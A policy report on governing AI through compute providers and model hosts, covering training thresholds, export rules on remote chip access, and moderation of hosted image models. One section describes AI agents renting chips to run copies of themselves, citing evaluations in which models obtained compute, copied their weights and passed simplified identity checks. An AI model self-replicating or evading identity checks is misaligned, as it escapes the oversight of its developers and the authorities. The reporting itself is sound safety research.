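A chip's peak speed is the most operations per second it can perform in theory. Utilisation is the share of that speed it reaches in practice, which is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 × 10¹² operations per second in a number format common in training. At 40% utilisation it performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or 70 million chip-hours. The table assumes a rent of $2 per chip-hour.

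| Training run (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Chips needed for 90 days | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 70,000 | 33 | $140,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 700,000 | 325 | $1.4 million |
| 10²⁵ | 7 million | 3,250 | $14 million |
| 10²⁶ | 70 million | 32,500 | $140 million |

The estimated number of chips depends on the assumptions. Heim and colleagues say that 10²⁶ operations would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At the peak speed used here, the same utilisation and duration would require about 38,000 chips, so they presumably assumed a slower speed. Either way, the customer would be renting tens of thousands of chips.

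The provider can estimate the total computation a customer used from billing data and a guess at utilisation. This total is an upper limit for any single job, because the customer may have used the chips for many smaller ones. If it is below the legal threshold, the provider doesn't need to check further. If it is above, the provider can classify the workloads using measurements such as power use, memory traffic and the chips' own counters, and work out how much of the total went into training.

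Very few customers can spend $140 million on one training run, and there are few providers to supervise. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), most AI development happens on rented chips, and outside China most data centres that can train large models belong to a few companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

A researcher who rents eight H100s for a month pays about $11,500. At 40% utilisation, those chips perform about 8 × 10²¹ operations, roughly one twelve-thousandth of the 10²⁶ threshold. The provider can tell from the bill alone that this customer is far below the threshold, without checking the researcher's passport, monitoring the chips or asking about the project. This is the best argument that control through compute providers can place little burden on individuals, but it holds only while the threshold stays high.

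A compute threshold can be set lower for dangerous subjects, but a provider cannot confirm from outside which training runs the lower threshold covers. A 2023 US executive order, rescinded in January 2025, required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). A run of 10²³ FLOP costs about $140,000 in the table, which a university laboratory might be able to afford. To check compliance, a provider would have to ask every customer with a run of that size what data they were using.

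### Small jobs and cheaper training

Much of the harm that worries people can be done with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, so fine-tuning a model of 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations. One H100 can do that in under three and a half hours, for about $7. Fine-tuning an image model to produce nudes is a similar job, and any threshold low enough to catch it would also catch almost every customer a provider has.

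Inference is also hard to detect when one person generates a few texts or pictures. *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports that the price of inference at a given level of performance fell at least tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. But inference becomes visible at a large scale. Computing power limits how many copies of a model can run at once and how fast they work, so a provider could notice an unexpected deployment of thousands of copies without knowing what they were doing.

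Heim and colleagues accept the general limitation, saying that compute providers are most useful against risks from large-scale training and deployment and that governments need other measures for the rest. This is a reasonable reply if the main worry is the next frontier model, but it implies that compute providers are the wrong intermediary for dealing with sexual deepfakes.

The threshold also becomes less useful over time, for two reasons. As developers spend more on computing power, more models cross a fixed line. Epoch AI projects that any rule of this type will have to either cover many models or have its threshold raised. Meanwhile, better methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. If, for illustration, the number of operations needed fell by a factor of three each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations and $140 million today would take about 10²⁴ operations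 and $1.7 million in four years, even if chips became no cheaper.

Raising the threshold to deal with the growing number of models makes it easier for capable models to fall below it. Before changing the threshold, a regulator would have to know what models of each size can do, which is hard to track because developers' scores on most standard tests reach the maximum within months or years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical method that puts many tests on one scale, so that researchers can compare models that never took the same test. A method like this could help a regulator decide when to move the threshold, although the provider would still be measuring operations rather than ability.

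### Splitting a training run

A customer can also divide a large run among several providers so that each sees only a modest job. Heim and colleagues compare this to "structuring" in finance, where criminals break up a payment to stay below a reporting limit. They think a well-placed threshold makes splitting a run impractical. A new generation of models has typically needed about ten times as much computing power as the last, so if the threshold is just above what today's models need, a developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough chips and avoid detection by all of them.

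This reply depends on the threshold being kept up to date. A customer can split a run that is only slightly above the limit between two providers and stay under it at each. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record a customer's computing speed as well as the total computation, since a customer who does only part of a run with one provider may still be computing at the speed of a frontier run. They also propose that providers share information in a form that protects trade secrets, and note that this could raise competition law problems.

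Finding a customer who has split a job across accounts means connecting accounts that each look ordinary, which requires reliable identities for customers well below the threshold. A government that worries more about splitting will therefore want to identify more ordinary users, a drawback the proposal does not fully address.

Technical progress has made the worry more serious. Chips in a training run used to exchange results almost constantly over very fast connections, which kept large runs inside one facility. Newer methods let groups of chips work alone for longer between exchanges. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes INTELLECT-1, a training run over the internet in which the groups synchronised only once every 38 minutes. It concludes that splitting a run has become significantly more feasible, that detection will be hard unless providers share information, and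 that nobody knows how likely developers are to try.

Sources disagree mostly about how far this will go. In the pessimistic case, given by *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade if the methods continue to scale. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that training of this kind is growing about twentyfold a year and is technically feasible at the frontier, but that the groups doing it are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of computing power this decade. In Rahman's model, a distributed training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about three times as much as a centralised one, and a distributed run of 10²⁶ operations needs about $3.8 billion of hardware.

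These estimates are compatible, because a method can work at frontier scale and still be too expensive for almost anyone to use there. The companies that can afford it have less reason to hide, and in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI expects them to build single sites of several gigawatts before they spread runs across the country. If they did spread them, a dozen enormous data centres owned by a well-known company would still be easy to find. Smaller runs are a greater threat to compute governance because the extra cost is affordable, and the threat grows as those runs produce more capable models. Rahman proposes adding other sources of evidence, such as chip tracking, whistleblowers and forensic accounting, to the monitoring of large clusters.

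### Chips at home

Some users need no compute provider at all. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on a single top-end gaming chip performed as well as the best models of any kind had 6 to 12 months earlier. Such a chip then cost under $2,500. The real gap may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

The finding is about running a model, which takes far less hardware than training one. A compute provider could in principle have refused to serve the customer who trained those models, but it can't refuse the people who run them at home.

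Refusing to rent out chips therefore does little to prevent harmful uses that last year's best models can already support. A provider can delay access to abilities that only the newest models have, and the Epoch figures suggest that it may take about a year for those abilities to reach a gaming computer. The delay is a modest benefit, but it could be valuable if defenders use the time, for example to repair software flaws that a new model has made easier to find.

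### When the customer is an AI system

So far there has been a person or a company behind every account. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, could in principle open an account and rent chips to run a copy of its own model. If nobody told it to do so, there would be no user to punish. A court might still hold the developer responsible, but only an intermediary could stop the copy from running. Heim and colleagues mention that a provider might have to disable an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. For now, the provider could do this only by closing the account.

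The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined the necessary skills in RepliBench, published in April 2025. The benchmark's 20 families of tasks cover obtaining money and computing power, copying out a model's weights, setting up a copy on new machines and keeping it running. The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families when it had ten attempts at each task, and in 9 on the hardest versions. Models could rent machines from cloud companies but struggled to pass know-your-customer checks.

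The checks became a weaker obstacle within the year. In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, AISI found that models' success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%. It also found that models could complete simplified versions of some early steps, including the identity checks needed to pay for computing power. AISI still thought it unlikely that a model could carry out the whole sequence undetected in the real world. The results came from controlled tests, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested.

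Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that websites were offering AI-generated photographs of fake identity documents. A provider that investigates a customer's beneficial owner and has staff review each large order would be much harder to fool than one that accepts an uploaded picture. But a model renting chips to run one copy of itself would need far fewer than it would to train a successor, too few to trigger any special checks under Heim and colleagues' proposal.

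## What have governments required of compute providers?

US officials have tried since 2021 to make compute providers check who their customers are. Most of these attempts ended before any provider had to comply. The broadest requirement now in force took effect on 19 November 2026. It applies to data centres outside the United States that rent a lot of computing power to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

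### From hackers to training runs

On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records on them. The order was a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers for attacks and disappeared before investigators could identify them.

The department still had no such rules when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. The order required developers to report the largest training runs and companies to disclose any cluster with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. It also called for a rule requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

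In January 2024 the US Commerce Department combined the requirements that two executive orders set for cloud companies into one proposed rule. A company would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and IP address, identify the customer's owners, and report the training runs the rule covered. The identity checks would have applied to accounts of any size, including free trials. A company would also have had to ask every customer to find out which ones were foreign, so the proposal would have affected far more people than Heim and colleagues' scheme.

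President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. His 2021 order did not depend on the 2023 order, but no final rule appears to have followed.

California came closer to what Heim and colleagues proposed. SB 1047, a state bill on frontier model safety, would have applied whenever a customer rented enough computing power to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and costing more than $100 million. The cluster's operator would have had to identify the customer, assess whether it intended to train such a model, keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's machines promptly. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. SB 53, which California passed a year later, imposes duties on frontier developers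 but not on the firms that rent them machines.

### Export controls take over

Since then the US government has mostly relied on export controls, which limit who outside the country may receive advanced chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes the main exceptions, which covered buyers in 18 allied countries and small orders of up to 26,900,000 TPP (total processing performance) per buyer per year. A large cloud company could also get a single authorisation to build data centres around the world if it kept at least 75% of its controlled chips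 in the United States and certain allied and partner countries. The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) relaxed its policy on selling chips such as NVIDIA's H200 to China. It now reviews export licence applications case by case, whereas before it presumed it would deny them. One condition is that the buyer checks its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. The Commerce Department withdrew a separate draft rule on chip exports in March.

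Congress had meanwhile been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over the remote use of controlled chips. The bill had some bipartisan support but had not become law by 18 November 2026, according to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a briefing from the American law firm WilmerHale.

### Renting what you cannot buy

A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy the best chips could still rent time on them in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces how this business grew. In October 2023 BIS prohibited exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not say whether this included a chip that stayed in Malaysia while a company in Shanghai used it over the internet. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked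 among the top ten importers of AI chips, and data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers. Some of the chips probably went on to China, but renting seemed to avoid the legal risk of smuggling.

The best-known company in this market is Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre operator that bought large numbers of NVIDIA chips and was an official NVIDIA partner. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) summarises the US government's account. Investigators began looking into possible export violations in 2024 and asked NVIDIA for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list. The government first acted publicly against the company 17 months later, on 23 November 2026, when it added Megaspeed and six other firms to the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that suppliers may not ship controlled goods to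 without a licence.

Nobody has proved that Megaspeed diverted chips. The listing cites a "significant risk" of diversion, but Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that it does not state that any took place. Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal* reports that one of the other firms is a subsidiary of Alibaba, which denies ever diverting restricted chips and plans to challenge the decision.

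The Megaspeed case became a political scandal in late October 2026. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered a former Megaspeed executive a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to NVIDIA's chief executive. China has rejected the espionage allegations. The remote-access rule appeared less than three weeks later, and *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal. But the allegations against Megaspeed are mainly about smuggling, while the rule deals mostly with rentals that many companies had believed were legal.

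### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires chip sellers to check data centres, and data centres to check their tenants. The United States has little direct authority over data centres in other countries, but it controls the supply of chips they need, and the rule uses this control to impose the checks. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication while the public could still comment.

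Anyone who exports or passes on advanced chips now needs a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to give certain companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, so it applies to a Chinese company's London subsidiary.

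A server maker selling 2,000 H100s to an operator in Japan must ask what the operator knows about its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the operator refuses to answer or can't, which export lawyers call a red flag, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. If the answers are satisfactory, the sale can go ahead without a licence under this part of the rule. The seller must then notify the operator in writing that a later change of use may need permission, and keep a record of the notice, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

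A year later the operator rents 1,000 of those chips to a Chinese AI company. No chip has moved, but BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Japan, so the operator now needs a licence. The duty falls on whoever has the chips, even if they had no part in the original export. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the duty also covers chips already installed abroad.

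BIS will judge licence applications case by case. The main exemption is for recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop, if the supplier tells BIS the customer's name and the amount of computing power. Systems that generate text, images or other new content do not qualify. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need a licence regardless of who will use them, because BIS thinks diversion is more likely there. Recipients with a US headquarters or parent are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter sends BIS monthly reports.

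Data centres that already served the listed companies have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and stresses that operators must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. Operators without one face "future export restrictions", probably a serious threat to businesses that must keep buying new chips. The provision covers operators that supply a "significant volume" of computing power. It does not define the term, although BIS seems to have the 12,000,000 threshold in mind.

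The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because their chips have not been exported. Under the rule, a Chinese company needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s in Japan but not in Virginia. The January 2024 proposal would have covered that company, since it applied to foreign customers of US cloud companies.

### How much computing power is 12,000,000 TPP?

TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each number it handles:

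TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The National Law Review uses 15,832 and finds that 758 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each, would cross the threshold. With newer chips, 334 B200s or 223 B300s would be enough.

At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, or 2.3 × 10²⁴ in 90 days. This is about a fortieth of 10²⁶, so the same chips would need more than ten years for a run of that size. At $2 per chip-hour, the customer would pay about $3.3 million for the 90 days. The table compares the threshold with those in earlier US measures.

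| Measure | Smallest case covered | Size in H100s | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks proposed in 2024 | Any foreign customer | No minimum | No final rule |
| Cluster reports under Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁰ operations per second | About 101,000 | Ended in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | Enough to train a 10²⁶ model | About 32,500 for 90 days | Ended by veto in 2024 |
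| AI Diffusion Rule | 26,900,000 TPP per buyer per year | About 1,700 | Never in effect in practice |
| November 2026 rule | 12,000,000 TPP for companies from listed countries | 758 | In force |

WilmerHale calls the new threshold notably low. The comparison with the AI Diffusion Rule is a little misleading, because that rule counted chips shipped to a buyer, while the new threshold counts the computing power that listed companies can use. But 758 chips are far fewer than a developer needs to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

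A low threshold makes it harder to split a large training run. To reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, a developer would have to rent just under 758 H100s from each of 43 unconnected operators. With a threshold of 20,000 chips, two operators would be enough. But a low threshold also means BIS will have to consider many ordinary commercial projects. BIS says it wants to control running advanced models as well as training them, and a few hundred chips can serve a model to many people.

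The rule sets its threshold by computing speed, not total operations. A company that rents 5,000 H100s for one day crosses the threshold though it performs only about 1.7 × 10²³ operations, while one that rents 757 for five years stays below it though it could perform almost 5 × 10²⁵. This is reasonable because hardly anyone would spend five years training a model that would be outdated before it was finished.

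### The customer's customer

To comply, an operator has to count its chips and make harder decisions about which data centres to count together, which customers to group, and who benefits from a customer's work.

The threshold applies across "linked data centers", meaning sites with physical or digital connections that let them share work as one system. An operator therefore can't put 700 chips in each of two connected buildings and count them separately. It is less clear what happens when a customer rents from two unrelated operators and connects the machines itself. The sites might then count as linked, but neither operator would know, and the rule does not seem to create a shared record of customers that would help BIS find out.

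Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear whether an operator must add up the computing power it rents to separate companies from listed countries. For example, a hundred Chinese firms that each rent one server with eight H100s use 800 chips in total. If the operator must count these together, it has to know who owns every customer, even those renting a single server; otherwise it can ignore customers who rent only a few machines. BIS could settle the question after the comment period, which runs until mid-January 2027.

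Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing power for Chinese customers separate from the rest. This would make the counting easier, but a cautious operator might instead stop accepting them.

The rule also covers computing power that a data centre provides "for" a listed company through somebody else. BIS explains that this includes computing power provided to a customer from an unlisted country that trains models for a listed company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. If a Singapore start-up rents 1,000 H100s to run a chatbot and sells access to a firm in Beijing, the rule might apply to the data centre it rents from. A rule written for chips can therefore affect which customers an inference provider like this start-up accepts.

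Data centre operators have to rely on what customers declare about all this, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to rewrite their contracts to get the information. The recommender exemption also depends on customer declarations, because an operator can't tell from outside whether a model is ranking videos or generating them. Operators face strict requirements to question customers, but much of the rule's effect will depend on whether customers answer truthfully.

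### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS had previously advised companies that its regulations did not cover selling computing power, since the seller ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a new law to control remote access. A company challenging the rule in court could cite both facts.

BIS argues in the rule that it is regulating chips and what people do with them, as export controls have long done. This argument seems stronger for new sales, where BIS only attaches a condition to an export, than for an operator that has owned its chips for years and changes only the tenant.

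There is also a dispute about whether the rules already covered past rentals. BIS now says that its October 2023 restriction on chips "for an entity" in China always applied to rentals where such a company was the only or main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its computing power. It advises companies that broke the restriction under this reading to report themselves. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes this as an expansive "clarification", and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past projects contestable.

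The two tests can give opposite results. An operator with 10,000 H100s that rents 4,900 to one Chinese company passes the 50% test but exceeds the new threshold more than sixfold. An operator with 1,000 that rents 600 to one such company fails the 50% test but stays below the new threshold. In early November, NVIDIA told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. An operator that followed this instruction could still have been violating the new rule two weeks later.

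Congress may settle the question of authority. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to add the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill. Part of the act is meant to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in overseas data centres. The package also includes the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have location tracking or another way of keeping track of them. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for decades. NVIDIA has already announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States must install its software for locating chips.

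### National rivalry and AI safety

The main purpose of the rule is to keep China and other rivals of the United States from using American computing power. BIS is open about this. Its stated concerns include weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.)

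Some of these are also AI safety concerns, but the rule sorts customers by where they are headquartered, not by what they do. A Chinese company that wants 1,000 H100s for cancer research needs a licence, while a careless developer from the United States or France could rent 100,000 in Japan without answering any questions about safety. The list of countries in Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also includes Haiti, Lebanon and Cambodia, where frontier AI laboratories are unlikely to be based.

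US policy has been inconsistent even on rivalry with China. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. If Tencent's chips were H200s, which have the same total processing performance (TPP) as H100s, their combined TPP would be about 200 times what Tencent can now rent abroad without a licence. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and NVIDIA has since stopped supplying H200s to China.

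Several parts of the rule would still be useful for safety. Ownership checks make it harder to hide behind a shell company. The provision on linked sites addresses one way of splitting a training run, and the requirement to get permission for a change of use continues checks after the sale. A government could keep these parts and replace the headquarters test with one that covers any customer renting tens of thousands of chips. The rule would then include most of the identity checks that Heim and colleagues want, but it still wouldn't require anyone to report large training runs or verify what developers claim about them.

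The rule does not cover how a model behaves or whether anyone has tested it. BIS reviews licences one by one, so it could in principle attach safety conditions to individual licences, but nothing in its stated policy suggests that it will. The first licences are not due until February 2027, so there is no evidence yet about how many operators will comply.

### Rules in other places

Other governments require less, or something different. In the European Union, the NIS2 Directive requires cloud companies and data centres to manage cybersecurity risks and report serious incidents. These duties resemble the security role that Heim and colleagues describe, but they don't include finding out who is training a large model. The EU's Data Act instead makes it easier for customers to switch cloud companies. The United Kingdom also has security rules for cloud companies, and a bill the government introduced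 in November 2025 would extend them to large data centres.

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies that provide internet access, publishing and messaging services to verify users' real identities and to refuse service to anyone who will not identify themselves. Chinese cloud companies routinely ask for identification when a customer opens an account, so a student renting one chip has to provide it just as a large laboratory does.

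Malaysia hosts many of the data centres that the US rule is about. Since July 2025 it has required a permit and 30 days' notice to export American AI chips or ship them onward through the country. Shortly before the US rule appeared, its trade minister said data centres would also have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia has a strong reason to cooperate, because BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. The Malaysian government could learn from the disclosures how many chips a data centre has and roughly how heavily they are used, but not who is renting them.

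## What can a model host see and stop?

A compute provider knows how much computing a customer does, but rarely what it is for. A model host has the model, its name, its description and often some sample outputs. But once someone has downloaded the model, the host learns nothing about what they do with it.

### Storing a model and running one

Whether a host can stop a harmful use depends mostly on whose machines run the model.

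| | The host stores the file | The host runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| What it can see | Name, description, files, number of downloads | Prompts and outputs as well |
| What it can refuse | The whole file, to everyone or to some visitors | A single request, a user or the whole service |
| What removal does | Stops new downloads, while existing copies still work | Ends that service for everyone at once |

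Besides storing models, Hugging Face ran 1.5 million "Spaces" by July 2026. These are small web apps that let visitors try a model in their browser. The uploader writes a Space's code and Hugging Face supplies the machine, so the company can shut a Space down immediately but has no single place to insert a filter that would work in all of them.

Civitai also lets people generate images on its own site, and in November 2023 it extended its content rules to those images. Gorwa and Veale quote a user who reacted to the site's stricter rules by spending an hour downloading every celebrity model he had liked, in case Civitai deleted them. In April 2024 Civitai launched Vault, private storage that lets users keep access to a model even after the site removes it.

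GitHub, the largest site for sharing software, mainly stores files. Ollama, a program that fetches language models from an online library, normally runs them on the user's own computer. Ollama can remove a model from the library, but it cannot see the prompts.

### What hosts can do short of deletion

Hugging Face's first terms of service, from May 2021, did little more than require content to be lawful and allow the company to remove it at any time. The company wrote a fuller policy after the GPT-4chan affair, and since June 2023 the same rules have covered models, datasets and comments. They prohibit sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, any sexual content involving minors, and code designed to break into computers.

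Hosts often prefer milder measures to deletion. They can put a warning label on a model, leave it out of search results, switch off its demo page or show it only to people with an account. Hugging Face also lets uploaders "gate" a model, which requires visitors to accept a licence and share their contact details before downloading it.

Gating works better when somebody checks the applicants. For Meta's Llama 2, Hugging Face admitted only people whose email addresses were on a list supplied from outside Hugging Face. With ordinary gating, nobody verified the contact details, and Gorwa and Veale suggest that this may amount to "friction theatre". Even a vetted user can share the model file. Meta restricted its first LLaMA model to researchers, but it quickly appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. During the GPT-4chan affair, Hugging Face's staff said they could not find any licence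 or gate that would restrict the model to researchers.

Account bans have a similar weakness, since a banned uploader can register again unless the host verifies identities. Civitai seemed reluctant to ban accounts in 2023, and mostly deleted models and images without acting against the uploaders.

Filters check what a user asks for or what the model produces. In 2023 Civitai sent every uploaded image to Amazon's image-recognition service, which flagged possible adult content for moderation. Civitai's users complained that the automated checks removed legitimate models and missed some of the worst ones. A host can also rely on a filter only on its own machines, because people who run a downloaded model can choose whether to use one.

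### Why the file does not reveal the use

Gorwa and Veale argue that a model is harder to moderate than a finished social media post because it is both content and an open-ended tool.

A model is content in the sense that people can extract some of its training material. GPT-J, the model behind GPT-4chan, memorised at least 1% of its training text. A model can also combine facts from several sources into a profile of a person, or imitate someone's voice saying words they never said. If a simple prompt makes a model reproduce an illegal picture, hosting the model is much like hosting the picture in a compressed file. But the host can't find the picture by opening the model file, which contains only numbers.

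The same model weights can serve many purposes, including some that the developer never considered. A host could judge a model by what the uploader intended, by what people have done with it, or by what it is capable of. Gorwa and Veale compare these standards to intent, knowledge and strict liability in law. Intent is the easiest to assess, because uploaders often describe it on the model's page. Misuse is harder to assess because it mostly happens outside the host's platform. Capability requires testing, and removing every model with a potential harmful use would leave few useful ones.

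GitHub's experience with two deepfake tools illustrates the difficulty. The earlier one, faceswap, puts one person's face on another person's body in a video. Its developers wrote in the project's introduction that it was not for "inappropriate content", but some of them contributed through anonymous second accounts, which is unusual on a site where programmers build a reputation through their work. In 2018 GitHub began requiring people to log in before downloading faceswap, but it seems to have dropped this requirement the next year. By late 2023 more than 45,000 users had marked the project as a favourite.

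The other tool, DeepNude, appeared in 2019. It replaced the clothes in a photograph with a naked body and worked only on women. Its creator withdrew it after a public outcry, but other people uploaded copies and a reverse-engineered version of the model. After users reported these uploads, GitHub disabled the projects, citing its ban on sexually obscene content. Several copies were still on GitHub in late 2023.

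DeepNude and faceswap can both produce sexual deepfakes. GitHub could act quickly against DeepNude because the program had no other purpose, while people also use faceswap for jokes and political satire. Even so, the rule GitHub applied was an awkward fit, because it concerned pornographic posts and did not distinguish between a picture and software that could make one.

A host that finds it hard to judge how a model is used may rely on whatever written rule is available. In August 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that apparently generated singing in a synthetic version of Xi Jinping's voice. It cited a ban on "religious and political activities" in the licence of the voice software used to build the model. The company at first published a partly redacted version of the takedown request. After press reports it revealed more and said the rights holder had sent the request, though Gorwa and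 Veale could not tell whether officials had applied pressure. In 2021 the Chinese authorities had sent GitHub requests about similar tools, which GitHub apparently refused to remove worldwide.

Hugging Face easily recognised whose voice it was, but it removed something that many countries would protect as satire. Recognising a real person therefore isn't enough to determine whether a model is harmful.

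### The AI Forensics audit

The most detailed evidence about models that a host runs itself comes from the watchdog group AI Forensics. Its report *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, July 2026) describes three tests of Hugging Face's Spaces.

The first test looked for safeguards in the apps' source code. The researchers collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories, up to 100 per category, and had a language model read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% checked their outputs, and none checked the user's prompt or picture. The sample contained nearly 500 Spaces, according to Senator Maggie Hassan's letter to Hugging Face (Joint Economic Committee, 2026), so about 15 checked their outputs. Most of these used a ready-made filter that withholds images that look sexually explicit.

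The researchers then asked each of the nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces, in one plain sentence, to make the person in a picture topless. The picture was AI-generated, so the test harmed no real person. Seven models complied. The researchers did not try to trick the other two, which might have complied with a cleverer request.

For the last test, the researchers published decoy image-editing Spaces that returned only an error message, and recorded what visitors asked for. In one week the decoys received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages, and 73% of these, or about 790, were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 95% of those people were women. The researchers used another model to classify the requests and checked part of its work by hand.

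About 6.7% of the sexual requests, or roughly 50, targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of the submissions involved a recognisable person such as a celebrity, so a host that protected only famous people would miss nearly all of this abuse.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound for the explicit content such Spaces handle, because they did not advertise the decoys as sexual. This is doubtful because the decoys never worked, so someone determined to get a nude picture may have tried several wordings, each of which counted as a new submission. To protect privacy, the researchers kept no record of accounts or addresses, so they cannot say how many people were involved. They also don't know how many of the pictures showed real people. Still, hundreds of attempts in a week to undress someone is a lot for decoys that looked like ordinary photo editors, even if a few dozen persistent users made most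 of the attempts.

Of the first two tests, one examined the code of Spaces and the other examined what models could do, so neither shows that a particular Space would digitally undress someone from start to finish. Hugging Face might also have had safeguards outside the uploaders' code.

### Could Hugging Face check its Spaces?

Hassan's letter of 30 July cites WIRED's report of Hugging Face's response. Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools use safeguards, but said it was not technically able to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Hassan asked what the company had tried and how many Spaces it had removed.

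AI Forensics answered the technical claim with a prototype. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) explains that a detector must do more than find nudity, because people can make sexual images consensually. It must also establish that the output shows the person in the original photograph. Existing open-source programs can do both jobs, with one comparing the two faces and another checking the output for sexual content.

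The prototype automatically feeds pictures to a Space and examines the output. It can do this because 83% of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces are built with Gradio, a software framework that lets other programs operate almost any app made with it. The prototype found several Spaces that could undress people, which closes the gap left by the July tests. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the project's web page, says deploying such a system would substantially reduce the risk.

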